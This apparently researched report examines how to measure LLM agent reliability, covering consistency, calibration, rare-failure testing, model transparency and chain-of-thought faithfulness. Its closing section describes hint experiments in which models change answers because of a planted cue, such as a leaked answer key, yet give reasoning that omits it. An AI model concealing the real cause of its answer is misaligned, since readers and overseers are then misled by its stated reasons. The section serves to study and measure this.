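An error in the preprint's formula made agents look less consistent than they were. It gave zero to any task on which the five runs did not all agree, so four successes out of five counted the same as an even split. The final version corrects this, so the preprint's range of 30% to 75% is no longer a fair description of their consistency. The corrected score has a smaller, upward bias, because five runs sometimes agree by luck. Service A, whose true score is 0.64, would average about 0.71 over five runs.

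Most agents handled tool faults and changed formats well. Rewording caused more trouble, especially on GAIA, where an agent that reads a question slightly differently may follow a completely different line of research. Rabanser and colleagues find it counterintuitive that agents can handle technical failures but not a paraphrase, but their method may partly explain this result. In the paper's pseudocode, the test software retries a failed call up to three times, with successive recovery chances of 30%, 50% and 70%, before it returns an error. All three retries fail about one time in ten, so if the software ran as described, only about 2% of calls returned an error to the agent.

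The clearest improvement was in calibration. Earlier models often reported high confidence on tasks they had failed, while the confidence of recent models, especially Anthropic's, was much closer to their true success rates on GAIA. On τ-bench, every agent was still severely overconfident, although the newer Claude models had improved modestly. Errors in a benchmark's answer key can distort calibration scores too. Including the 24 faulty tasks made agents look more overconfident, because an agent that was rightly sure of its answer could still be marked wrong.

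Discrimination improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, and in some of the latest models it got worse. The most accurate agent on the tracker succeeded at 80.0% of tasks but tied for the lowest discrimination score, 0.54, so its stated confidence gave users almost no indication of which tasks it had failed.

Recent models also broke fewer rules. On τ-bench, the most common violation was a wrong charge or refund. Rabanser and colleagues describe most violations as low to moderate in severity, but for nine of the 15 agents, the average severity on the tracker was above the value for a medium violation. GPT-4o made these judgments. It is older than most of the models it judged, and the researchers acknowledge that using a model as a judge raises its own questions about reliability.

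The team also notes that its two benchmarks cover a small part of what agents do, and that it used only one scaffold for each. It adds that setting the temperature to zero may have made agents look more reliable than they would be at the settings that maximise accuracy. The tracker still lists the same 15 agents and nothing released after May 2026, so it doesn't show whether newer models follow the same pattern.

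The overall reliability score is a poor guide to how often an agent succeeds. The least accurate agent on the tracker succeeded at only 16.7% of tasks but scored 0.69 for overall reliability, compared with a best score of 0.87. The metrics are designed to be independent of accuracy, so the score mostly describes the pattern of an agent's failures and how well the agent anticipates them. In engineering, reliability depends directly on how often failures occur, so an agent that fails at five tasks in six would not be called reliable.

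Rabanser and colleagues accept the engineering definition as a long-term goal but argue that it doesn't yet suit general-purpose agents, because an agent may encounter any website, tool or request and people have not agreed on what counts as failure. Zhao thinks the definition already applies. This dispute matters less for the hospital, because writing discharge instructions is a narrow task and the hospital can measure the failure rate directly. The four dimensions would help it decide what to do about the failures it finds.

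### Would a capable enough model be reliable anyway?

Rabanser and colleagues argue that developers can't count on better accuracy alone to make models reliable, because it guarantees reliability only when accuracy is perfect. A model that was always right would also be perfectly consistent, and it could truthfully report total confidence. Current agents are far from perfect accuracy on realistic tasks, and researchers keep writing harder benchmarks as models improve. Until agents reach it, two with the same accuracy can still fail in ways as different as A and B do.

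The objection is stronger than this reply suggests. Harder benchmarks are irrelevant to someone whose task stays the same, since writing discharge instructions does not become more difficult when researchers publish a new test. High accuracy also guarantees a minimum level of consistency. An agent with an average accuracy of 80% could have an outcome consistency as low as 0.36, but at 99% it could not fall below 0.96. The tracker's results fit this pattern, as its four most accurate agents also have the four highest scores for outcome consistency.

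But accuracy does not guarantee discrimination, as the agent with 80.0% accuracy showed. An accuracy of 99% would fall far short of what the hospital needs. If every error were serious, the service would produce ten seriously wrong drafts a day, while the hospital's limit is one every ten days. In *New Paper*, a post about the preprint, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan estimate that an agent working alone in a high-stakes setting would need an accuracy of 99.9% to 99.999% before the pattern of its failures stopped mattering. The hospital's limit of one serious failure in 10,000 is in the middle of that range.

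The three researchers doubt that agents based on language models are on course to get there, but they admit they could be wrong. A straight line through their early results would reach perfect reliability in three years. They expect slower progress because they think going from 99% to 99.9% will be about as hard as going from 90% to 99%. Their data can't confirm this judgment about future engineering.

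How much a model can do also depends heavily on the success rate required. METR's usual time horizon is for a 50% success rate, but it also publishes an 80% horizon, which is shorter because models fail more often at longer tasks. METR estimates both by fitting a curve that relates the model's success rate to the logarithm of task length.

Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of ten hours and an 80% horizon of two. Extending the same curve to a success rate of 99.99% would give a horizon of less than one second. That estimate isn't reliable, because failures on very short tasks are too few to determine the curve's shape there. But it shows why a long 50% or even 80% horizon is no evidence that a model can do a job with only one failure in 10,000 attempts.

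### Repeating the same prompt

Running a prompt five times will usually miss a failure that happens one time in 20. In *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling*, Broadwater (2026) looked for such failures by giving four models about 225 safety prompts and collecting many answers to each. Harmful answers, incoherent answers and compliance with requests that the model should have refused counted as failures.

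Broadwater began with three answers per prompt at temperature zero, roughly as an ordinary benchmark would. For 81.7% of prompt-model pairs, none of the three answers was a failure. Broadwater then collected 100 answers per prompt at temperature zero, 50 at 0.5 and 20 at 0.8. On some prompts that had looked safe, models occasionally failed, refusing on one run and complying on the next. For most prompts, the estimated failure rate stabilized only after 20 to 50 answers. Models with similar benchmark-style scores differed by up to a factor of two in how often they failed.

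Broadwater concludes that testing with few samples systematically underestimates risk, but this does not apply to the average failure rate. An average based on three answers per prompt is imprecise, but it is no more likely to be too low than one based on 100. Three answers are too few to identify which prompts are unsafe, because a prompt that fails 5% of the time will pass three trials in a row 86% of the time, and 100 in a row less than 1% of the time. The benchmark-style scores were also based on a different marking scheme from the failure rates, which may explain some of the twofold difference.

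The study is a single-author preprint, and its models (GPT-4o, gpt-oss-20b, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3N) are old or small, so its failure rates are weak evidence about current systems. The method is still useful for testing them. A hospital could draft instructions for the same difficult patient 100 times and check whether any draft omits the warfarin, although confirming a failure rate as low as one in 10,000 would take far more than 100 drafts.

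### Why models guess

A drafting service would be much safer if it could recognise a doubtful case and leave it to a doctor. Researchers call this abstention. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that models produce confident falsehoods partly because the usual training and testing methods reward guessing over admitting uncertainty.

Most benchmarks award one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Guessing therefore has a higher expected score than abstaining whenever the model has any chance of being right, however small. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) lists MMLU-Pro, GPQA, SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam among the prominent benchmarks that score answers this way. A developer who wants to lead those rankings has good reason to train a model that never abstains.

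A penalty for wrong answers changes the calculation. Suppose the tester wants the model to answer only when its chance of being right is above some threshold t. A right answer still earns 1 point and abstaining earns 0, but a wrong answer now costs t/(1 − t) points. The average score from answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t).

Multiplying this by (1 − t) gives p(1 − t) − (1 − p)t, which simplifies to p − t, so answering is worthwhile only if p is greater than t. The penalty is 1 point at a threshold of 50%, 3 at 75% and 9 at 90%. (The paper gives 2 for 75%, which appears to be a mistake.) If the hospital will accept only one serious failure in 10,000 drafts, t is 0.9999 and the penalty is 9,999 points. At 1,000 drafts a day, one serious failure would cancel the points earned from about ten days of good drafts.

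Some tests already penalise errors, but they are mostly specialised hallucination tests that don't change the incentives created by other benchmarks. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* proposes adding penalties to the mainstream benchmarks and stating the confidence threshold in the instructions. United Nations University gives the example of instructing a model to answer only if it is more than 75% confident, because a mistake loses three points. Stating the threshold matters because the right amount of caution depends on the use. A model should answer far more readily when it helps to brainstorm titles than when it writes medication doses.

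Developers can apply the same idea in training. According to *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, training that rewards only correct answers often makes a model's calibration worse. The researchers had their models state a confidence with each answer and added a Brier score to the reward. If a model is right with probability p and states confidence c, its average squared error is p(1 − c)² + (1 − p)c², which is smallest when c equals p. So the model gets the highest reward by reporting its true chance of being right. Accuracy and calibration both improved in their experiments.

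Abstention helps only if the model is less confident in the cases it would get wrong. Pan and colleagues consider a system's behaviour reliable when it detects that its reasoning is unsupported and passes the case to a person. But a service could avoid every error by abstaining every time, so the hospital would need to know how many cases the service passes to doctors and how many of its remaining drafts are wrong.

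Rabanser and colleagues plotted this trade-off by discarding each agent's least confident answers and recalculating its accuracy on the rest. On GAIA, most models became modestly more accurate. On τ-bench, most gained no more than they would have from discarding answers at random, and only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did somewhat better. If the drafting service behaved like the typical model on τ-bench, sending its least confident drafts to a doctor would catch no more errors than sending the same number chosen at random.

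## How much testing would show that serious failures are rare enough?

When a service's stated confidence doesn't reveal which drafts are wrong, the hospital needs to know how often drafts are wrong overall. The hospital accepts at most one serious failure in 10,000 drafts. Passing a test supports the claim that the service meets this limit only if a service with a higher failure rate would probably have failed the test.

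The failure probability per use, written p, is a sum over all the requests the service could receive:

p = Σ (how often request x occurs in real use) × (1 if the service fails on x, 0 if it doesn't).

Zhao gives this form of the formula for a program that always treats the same input the same way. A language model's output can vary between runs, so the 1 or 0 becomes the chance that the model fails on that request.

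As with the hospital's wards, the result depends on the mix of requests. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models*, tested GPT-4o on two sets of reading questions. It got 9.1% wrong in a set of yes/no questions about short passages and 44.8% wrong in a set of school-level multiple-choice questions. Someone who asked nine yes/no questions for every multiple-choice one would see a failure rate of 12.7%. With the mix reversed, the rate would be 41.2%. (The 44.8% looks suspicious, since the smaller GPT-4o mini got only 18.0% of the same set wrong, but the point about the mix doesn't depend on it.)

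### How many drafts the hospital must check

Suppose that drafts fail independently of one another, each with probability p. The chance that n drafts contain no failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below p, the hospital needs a test that a service failing at rate p would pass no more than 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p). For small p, ln(1 − p) is about −p, and ln 0.05 is about −3, so n is about 3/p. The hospital must therefore check about 30,000 drafts, or 30 days of the service's output, and find no serious failures. For 99% confidence, 0.05 becomes 0.01, whose logarithm is about −4.6, so the hospital must check about 46,000 drafts.

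The service can still pass if testers find one failure. The chance of at most one failure in n drafts is (1 − p)ⁿ + np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹, which falls to 5% when n is about 4.74/p. One failure in about 47,000 drafts therefore supports the same claim as none in 30,000. But the hospital has to choose between these two tests in advance. If the testers stop at 30,000 drafts when they have seen no failures and continue to 47,000 when they have seen one, a service exactly at the limit will pass about 7.6% of the time rather than 5%.

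The hospital also has to compare its limit with the upper bound on the failure rate, rather than with the observed rate. If testing finds one failure in 30,000 drafts, the observed rate is well within a limit of one in 10,000, but the 95% upper bound is about one in 6,300, which exceeds the limit. Zhao makes the same point with an invented customer-support service whose limit is 2.5%. Its estimated rate of serious failure is 1.8% and its upper bound is 2.9%, so the evidence does not justify accepting the service, even though the true rate may well be under 2.5%.

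Many good services will fail a test this strict. One that fails once in 20,000 drafts fails half as often as the hospital allows, yet it has only a 22% chance of getting through 30,000 drafts without a failure. A service that fails a tenth as often as allowed would pass 74% of the time. A supplier who expects to only just meet the requirement would want a longer test that allows a few failures.

### What happens when the assumptions fail

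The figure of 30,000 is a best case. It assumes that drafts fail independently, that the checkers notice every serious failure, that the test cases resemble real use and that nobody changes the service afterwards.

Failures in different drafts often share a cause. If one ward's records list medicines in an unusual way, the service may misread all of them, and the hospital learns little more from checking ten of that ward's patients than from checking one. A standard correction for similar cases multiplies the sample size by 1 + (k − 1)r, where k is the number of cases in a batch and r is the correlation between their outcomes. With batches of ten and a correlation of 0.1, the multiplier is 1.9, so the hospital would need about 57,000 drafts instead of 30,000. The correction was designed for averages, and it can require more cases than necessary when a test finds no failures. Under the beta-binomial,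 a common model of clustering, about 43,000 drafts would be enough. The hospital won't know which model is right, so planning for the larger number is safer.

The same problem arises when testers run the same prompt many times. Broadwater treated each answer as an independent trial, which is reasonable for estimating how often a model fails on a single prompt. But 100 answers to each of 225 prompts provide less evidence about overall reliability than one answer to each of 22,500 different prompts, because they cover only 225 situations.

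Checkers also miss failures. If the pharmacists overlook 20% of serious failures, a service that fails once in 10,000 drafts will appear to fail once in 12,500, and the hospital must check 30,000 / 0.8 = 37,500 drafts to compensate. With the correction for similar cases as well, the total is about 71,000. The hospital could estimate the share of failures missed by planting known errors among the drafts and counting how many the pharmacists catch, provided that the planted errors are as hard to spot as real ones. Measuring how often two checkers agree can't replace this test because, as Zhao notes, agreement can't reveal a bias they share. For example, two pharmacists who read only what is on the page will both overlook an omitted warfarin instruction.

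No sample size can correct for test cases that don't match real use. Suppose the service fails once in 1,000 drafts for patients who take ten or more medicines and once in 20,000 for everyone else. If 5% of patients take that many medicines, the overall rate is just under one in 10,000 and the service meets the limit. If the share rises to 15% in winter, the rate nearly doubles to about one in 5,200, although the software hasn't changed. Testing more summer discharges would give the hospital a more precise estimate of the summer rate, but it wouldn't measure the winter rate. Broadwater's failure rates have a similar limitation. In a preliminary experiment, they rose from about 5.5% at temperature zero to 7.6% at temperature 1.0, but the prompts came from a catalogue of risks, so these figures don't show how often an ordinary user would meet a failure.

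Finally, an update may invalidate the evidence. Pan and colleagues consider it expired once the model, the documents it draws on or its tools change. Koopman (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a mailing-list discussion, similarly argues that any update to a self-driving car's software, perhaps a weekly one, could invalidate the evidence from miles driven before it. If the hospital collects its 30,000 drafts from a month of live use and the supplier updates the model monthly, the test will be out of date by the time it is finished. The hospital would need a contract that freezes the model version, or a stock of old records on which to repeat the test.

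### Testing the risky cases more often

Importance sampling, which tests risky cases more often and then reweights the results, could reduce the number of tests needed. The size of the reduction depends on what the hospital already knows.

If the hospital knows nothing about where failures occur, choosing which cases to test doesn't reduce the number of tests it needs. Suppose again that 5% of patients take ten or more medicines. All the serious failures might be among these complex patients. A service at the limit would then fail on one in 500 of them, and ruling that out takes about 1,500 failure-free drafts. The failures might equally all be among the other patients, and ruling that out takes about 28,500. The total is again 30,000, split between the two groups in the same proportions as in ordinary sampling.

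If the hospital has good reason to believe that drafts for the simpler patients fail at most once in 200,000, almost all of the permitted failures must be among the complex patients. About 1,600 failure-free drafts for those patients would then be enough, which reduces the testing needed by about 95%. But confirming the one-in-200,000 rate by testing would take 600,000 drafts, so the evidence for it has to come from somewhere else. A short conventional program that compares each simple medication list with the prescriptions might provide that evidence.

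Reweighting can also make a result depend on a single case. If the hospital tests 1,500 drafts for simple cases and 1,500 for complex ones, a failure in a complex case adds only one in 30,000 to the estimated failure rate, while a failure in a simple case adds about one in 1,600 and puts the service far over the limit. Zhao therefore recommends looking for extreme weights and for kinds of request that the sample leaves out. Reweighting can't correct for a missing kind, such as drafts for patients on dialysis, because there are no results to reweight.

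### Why testing can't show extreme reliability

Engineers faced this problem in software for aircraft and nuclear plants long before language models. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 paper by NASA researchers Butler and Finelli, considers a system whose probability of failure during a ten-hour mission must not exceed one in a billion. At that limit, a single copy would run for an average of 1.14 million years before failing. Even with 10,000 copies running at once, testers would wait about 114 years on average for the first failure, and one failure is too few for a good estimate.

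Littlewood and Strigini (1993) reached a similar conclusion by a different method in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*. They considered an observer who starts with no opinion about a system and sees it run for a time t₀ without failing. For this observer, the probability that the system runs for a further time t without failing is t₀ / (t₀ + t), so there is an even chance that it will last as long again. To have an even chance of a billion failure-free hours, the observer must first see a billion. For the hospital, 30,000 drafts without a serious failure would mean even odds that the next 30,000 also contain none. This is compatible with the 95% claim, because many failure rates below one in 10,000 would still produce a failure within a month.

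Fixing faults as they are found doesn't get around the limit. In a program Butler and Finelli looked at, the probability of failure per input was 0.98 after testers removed one bug and below 0.001 after they removed six. If the trend continued, the program would meet the one-in-a-billion target after 23 removals, but finding the last of these bugs would take about 340,000 years. The bugs that cause the most failures tend to show up early, so later ones take longer to find and fixing them helps less. Littlewood and Strigini add that a fix can introduce a new fault of any size. If the supplier adjusts the drafting service after a failure in the hospital's test, the cautious course is to restart the count from zero.

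The hospital also can't simply add a second model to check the first. If each went wrong in one case in 100 and their errors were independent, both would go wrong in one case in 10,000, which is the hospital's limit. But experiments with software written by separate teams found much smaller gains than independence would predict. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are harder than others, so when one version fails, the other is more likely to fail too. Pan and colleagues report that agents built on the same model strongly tend to fail together. If the checking model missed 30% of the drafts that the first got wrong, the combined rate would be three in 1,000, or 30 times the limit. The hospital would have to measure how often both models fail on the same case, which requires the same kind of large test.

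The best-known modern version of the argument concerns self-driving cars. According to RAND, a research organisation, American drivers cover nearly three trillion miles a year, and 32,719 people died on the roads in 2013, or 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. In 2016 RAND's Kalra and Paddock calculated that self-driving cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their death rate was no higher, as *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* recounts. The figure is 3/p, where p is the death rate per mile. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

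Showing that the cars are somewhat better than human drivers is far harder. RAND estimated that demonstrating a 20% improvement would take five billion miles, over which we would expect more than 40 deaths even if the improvement were real. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) criticises RAND, the carmaker Volvo and Mobileye, a supplier of driver-assistance technology, for using a bell-curve approximation that is inaccurate when crashes are few, and proposes a method for counts between zero and ten. A better formula changes the required mileage, but observing rare events still takes many miles.

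Testers can run a drafting service faster than anyone will use it, which they can't do with a car or an aircraft. Butler and Finelli calculated that 16 days of testing could show that a system receiving one input a month met even their extreme target, if each test took a tenth of a second. But they warned that someone must also decide whether each answer is right, and that this often takes longer than running the program. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) returned to the subject in a newsletter article, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*. They observed that cheap computing had made very long simulated tests feasible, which made doubts about the test software and the oracle (the means of judging each answer) more important. Language models have the same problem, because a computer could generate 30,000 drafts overnight but pharmacists would then have to check them.

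### Using evidence from outside the test

These calculations assume that nobody knows anything about the system before testing it. A contributor to *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* objects that this is unrealistic, since any company developing a car would take many precautions that justify some confidence in it before it is driven on the road. On this view, the question is how much the test miles add to that confidence.

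Bayesian methods estimate how much testing is needed by combining a prior belief about the failure rate with test results. The prior is hard to choose because few people can honestly give a complete probability distribution for a failure rate. Conservative Bayesian methods, which Zhao recommends exploring for language models, require only a partial belief and assume the least favourable distribution that fits it.

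Suppose the hospital is 90% sure, before testing, that the service fails at most once in 100,000 drafts. In the worst case consistent with that belief, the failure rate has a 90% chance of being exactly one in 100,000 and a 10% chance of being just over one in 10,000. Each failure-free draft makes the higher rate slightly less likely, and after about 8,300 of them the probability that the service meets the limit reaches 95%. The hospital's prior confidence has reduced the checking by more than two-thirds. If it had been only 50% sure, it would have needed about 33,000 drafts, which is no reduction.

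A 90% prior is hard to justify, however. One basis might be the supplier's record with similar products. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that if a development method has succeeded n times out of n, and we knew nothing about it beforehand, the chance that it succeeds next time is (n + 1) / (n + 2). The supplier would need eight successes out of eight to justify 90%. Testing would take about 300,000 failure-free uses of each product to show that it failed at most once in 100,000 uses. There is also no accepted measure of how similar two pieces of software are, and it is hard to see how anyone would decide that a new language model was similar enough to its predecessor.

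Evidence from an earlier version of the same service is more promising. In mechanical engineering, a designer who improves only one weak part can carry over most of the old product's record. That argument doesn't apply directly to a language model, because retraining may change its behaviour anywhere. The hospital could still rerun the new version on the 30,000 patients it used before and have software compare the two lists of drugs and doses. If they matched for 98% of patients, pharmacists would need to reread only about 600 drafts. The comparison would miss failures that don't show up in the lists, such as a changed sentence about when to take a tablet. A supplier who had seen the old cases could also tune the new version to them.

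Hierarchical models share evidence between related kinds of task. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues call theirs HIP-LLM. Like the regression that NIST's researchers recommend, it treats test questions as samples from a wider population, but it also takes an explicit operational profile. The user divides the tasks into domains, such as coding, and subdomains, such as data-science problems in Python. Success rates within a domain come from a shared distribution with an average μ and a strength ν, which controls how closely the subdomains resemble one another. If a subdomain has C successes in N tests, its estimated success rate for given μ and ν is

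(C + μν) / (N + ν).

Suppose μ is 98% and ν is 80. If 18 of a ward's 20 drafts are good, its raw success rate is 90%, but the model's estimate is 96.4% because 20 drafts are few and other wards do better. With 1,800 good drafts out of 2,000, the estimate would be 90.3% because the ward's own record would outweigh the rest. HIP-LLM treats μ and ν as uncertain and averages over them. It then weights the subdomains by how often users need them. The user gives ranges for the prior's parameters instead of a single prior, and the method returns upper and lower bounds on the result.

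HIP-LLM also predicts the chance of completing a given number of future tasks without a failure, which is closer to what a hospital manager would ask. If the rate of serious failures is known to be one in 10,000 drafts, a hospital that produces 1,000 drafts a day has about a 90% chance of going a day without one and about a 5% chance of going a month.

The method has not yet been shown to work for rare failures. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues tried it on four models and four benchmarks, with failure rates between 9% and 58%, and they derived the operational profiles from the sizes of the datasets because they had no records of real use. At the hospital's limit, the prior would matter far more. After 1,000 failure-free drafts, an observer who began with a uniform prior, treating every failure rate as equally likely, would estimate a failure rate of about one in 1,000. Another, whose prior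 was equivalent to 10,000 earlier successes, would estimate about one in 11,000. The elevenfold difference would come entirely from their priors. Using a range of priors at least shows how much the estimate depends on them.

### What testing alone can support

The table gives the number of drafts that the hospital must check, without finding a serious failure, to rule out various failure rates with 95% confidence. The corrected figures allow for batches of ten with a correlation of 0.1 and for checkers who miss 20% of failures.

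| Failure rate to rule out | Drafts, ideal test | Drafts, corrected | Time to produce the corrected number at 1,000 a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 710 | Under a day |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 7,100 | A week |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 71,000 | Ten weeks |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 710,000 | Two years |
| 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 7.1 million | 20 years |
| 1 in 1 billion | 3 billion | 7.1 billion | 20,000 years |

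Testing alone can support a claim of one serious failure in 1,000 for most language-model services that handle separate, well-defined tasks. It can support a claim of one in 10,000 for the hospital, but only with a frozen version, a representative sample and an unusual amount of expert reading. One in 100,000 would probably require several hospitals to pool their results, or an automatic check accurate enough to replace most of the reading. For any service whose outputs people must judge, testing can provide only part of the evidence that failures are rarer than that.

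How low a failure probability one can demonstrate depends on the system, the available evidence and the budget. Littlewood and Strigini would object to reading these figures as fixed limits. In 2011 they denied ever having said that nobody can demonstrate a failure probability below one in 10,000 or 100,000, a view other writers had credited to them. A language model that only sorts letters into two piles, with a reliable record of which pile each letter belongs in, could be shown to have a much lower failure probability than one that writes medication instructions.

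It is harder to show that serious failures are rare in agents. HIP-LLM excludes agents because it assumes that each task starts with no memory of earlier ones. Zhao suggests that the unit of testing for an agent may have to be a whole assignment, including any harmful steps along the way. Each test would then take longer and be harder to judge, so the hospital could run fewer of them.

Rejecting a bad service takes far fewer drafts than accepting a good one. A service that met the hospital's limit would have less than a 5% chance of producing a serious failure in its first 500 drafts, whereas one that failed seriously once in every 100 drafts would almost certainly produce at least one. The hospital can therefore begin with 500 drafts and go on to the full test only if they contain no serious failure.

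If an organization can't feasibly run enough tests to show that failures are as rare as it needs, it has the choices that Littlewood and Strigini set out for other critical software. It can use the system with limited confidence, decline to use it, or openly accept a higher failure rate. They regard accepting a higher rate as a social and political decision about risk, which engineers shouldn't disguise by claiming more than their evidence can prove.

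## What does transparency mean for a language model, and can it be tested?

A hospital that can't run enough tests to show that serious failures are rare may ask the supplier for a transparent system, hoping that knowing how the service works will compensate for the missing evidence. Transparency could mean four different things here. The supplier could publish how the developer trained the model and what the model's limits are, explain how it ran its tests, have the service give reasons with every draft, or let researchers examine the calculations inside the model. A supplier may do one of these well and the others badly.

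Lucas, Buscemi and colleagues (2026) argue in *LLM-FACETS* that transparency is a relation between information and its audience, so a system can only be transparent to a particular audience. An engineer can learn something from the probability a model assigned to each token, but this probably won't help a compliance officer who must certify that the service doesn't invent medical facts. A test of transparency therefore has to specify a reader and a question that this reader should be able to answer.

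### What developers disclose about their models

Buyers, regulators and outside researchers depend on developers for basic facts, such as what data went into a model and how the company handles updates. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025), the third edition of a yearly index, scored 13 companies on how much of this information they make public. A company earns one point for each of 100 indicators whose written standard it meets. Of these, 34 cover the data, labour and computing power used to build the company's flagship model, 30 cover the model and its release, and 36 cover what happens once people use it.

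Seven companies filled in reports on themselves, and the researchers compiled the other six from public documents with help from an AI agent. Two researchers then scored every indicator independently and agreed on 89.4% of them. The companies could respond before the scores became final, and their responses raised the scores by almost ten points on average.

The average final score was 41 out of 100. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Companies disclosed least about their training data, their computing power and how people use their models. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI each earned at most three of the 34 points for the resources behind the model.

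The average rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, and much of the fall since then comes from changes to the index. Only nine of the 100 indicators stayed the same, 55 were new, and the researchers made several of the others stricter. They also added four companies with low scores (Alibaba, DeepSeek, xAI and Midjourney). Without those companies, the average would have been about 49.

Some of the decline is real. In 2024 AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power, energy and carbon emissions of its training, but in 2025 it did not. Meta released no technical report for Llama 4, and Google published its Gemini 2.5 report late, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) records that 30% of the companies approached agreed to submit a report, down from 74% the year before.

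The high agreement between scorers suggests that the index measures disclosure consistently. But it doesn't measure the quality of the models, so IBM's score of 95 is no evidence that its model makes few mistakes. The index also gives every indicator the same weight, so disclosing the water used in training counts as much as disclosing the rules for releasing new versions, though the hospital would care far more about the rules. Six of the 13 companies disclosed no such rules, and a hospital using one of their models might not know whether it was running the version it had tested. The scores apply to the flagship models of May 2025, which newer ones have since replaced.

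### What test reports leave out

A buyer who wants to rely on someone else's test needs to know how that test was run. Wan and colleagues found that 12 of the 13 companies published results on what their models can do, but only AI21 Labs and IBM published the code and prompts an outsider would need to repeat the tests. No company disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the test questions. Only four evaluated their model's risks before release and reported the results at release.

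*EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, 2025) reviews research on how developers report evaluations and finds that the reports often omit what ability a benchmark is meant to measure, which metric produced the score, or how the testers worded their prompts. The information they do include is often scattered across papers, code repositories and blog posts.

The proposed remedy is a short card that appears wherever people can download or use the model. It lists the languages and the kinds of input and output that the developer tested. For each ability, it gives the benchmark, the metric, and the score without worked examples in the prompt, along with any score obtained with them. It also has a separate section for safety tests and room for footnotes.

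The card that Dhar and colleagues made for OLMo 2, a small open model, shows why the format is useful. Only three of its nine capability scores came from prompts without worked examples. The other six used between three and 15 examples, so a reader who compared them with another model's scores could easily be comparing different tests. The safety row gives a score of 80.6, which combines six datasets according to a footnote, and the card makes it obvious that the metric is missing.

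A completed card can still leave out most of what the hospital needs. It has no standard place for the number of runs, the uncertainty of a score or the software around the model, although a buyer needs all three to interpret the score. Developers also choose which benchmarks to list. Dhar and colleagues warn of "compliance washing", in which a company satisfies a rule by disclosing something incomplete or flattering, and a card that does not demand completeness can't rule this out. (Companies' reasons for withholding information are a separate matter.)

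A useful report on the drafting service would name the version tested and describe where the patient records came from. It would define a serious failure, identify who judged the drafts, and give the numbers of drafts and failures. The hospital could check the report's quality by asking a second team to repeat the test from it. If the team had to ask the supplier what to do, the report would be incomplete.

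### Stated reasons and the hint experiment

Many current models generate a chain of thought, which is step-by-step reasoning that comes before the final answer. This reasoning explains the answer only if it is faithful, meaning that the stated reasons match what produced the answer. A clinician or patient might take an unfaithful chain of thought for an explanation, because it reads like one.

Researchers can't directly observe a model's reasons for an answer, so they introduce a reason themselves and check whether the model reports it. They give the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer, say B. They then ask the same question with a hint added, such as a claim that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C. If the model now answers C, the hint very probably caused the change. The researchers read the chain of thought to see whether it mentions the professor. If it gives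 only other reasons for C, it has left out the likely cause of the change. The faithfulness rate is the share of changed answers whose reasoning acknowledges the hint.

Early results were discouraging. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) found that models without special training in reasoning rarely mentioned such cues. Models with that training mentioned them more often, though the rate depended heavily on the cue. Later in 2025, Chen and colleagues reported that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned them 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, extends that study to 12 models that anyone can download. Hints in the text changed the answer in 10,276 cases, and the models acknowledged the hint in their reasoning in 69.7% of them. The rate for individual models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%, with no clear relation to their size.

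DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's study, nearly double its earlier score. The increase is poor evidence of progress, because Young's hints were more explicit, the marking differed and the model may have changed.

The marking method matters a great deal. In *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, Young (2026) marked the same 10,276 cases in different ways. One method searched the reasoning for telltale phrases and passed any case without them to a panel of three language models. The other asked a single model, Claude Sonnet 4, whether the reasoning treated the hint as a reason for the answer.

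| What the hint claims | Acknowledged, by phrase search and panel | Acknowledged, by Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|
| A professor favours this answer | 97.3% | 53.9% |
| The model gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 68.6% | 35.5% |
| Tags in the question mark this as the right answer | 60.4% | 69.9% |
| The automatic marking system expects this answer | 80.6% | 77.7% |
| Someone obtained this answer from the key without permission | 88.4% | 79.4% |
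| All hints | 82.6% | 69.7% |

The two methods disagree most about mentions of the professor's view. If the reasoning begins "The professor thinks it's C, but let me work it out" and then argues for C, a phrase search counts this as an acknowledgement. A stricter grader may not, because the reasoning presents the professor's view as beside the point. The choice of method also changes how the models rank, with Qwen3.5-27B first under one method and seventh under the other.

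The right method depends on what the reader wants to know. A mention is enough for someone who wants a warning that an outside opinion was present, but someone who wants to know why the model chose C needs the stricter standard. A published percentage therefore means little unless the reader knows which standard the researchers used.

Chance adds a smaller uncertainty. Young asked each question only once without a hint, and models sometimes change their answers for no visible reason. The claim about an earlier conversation changed the answer in only 650 of 5,976 runs. If chance alone had moved 2% of answers to the suggested option, it would account for about 120 of those 650 cases. The hint would have had no effect in those cases, so we wouldn't expect the reasoning to mention it. Asking each question several times without the hint would show how often answers change by chance.

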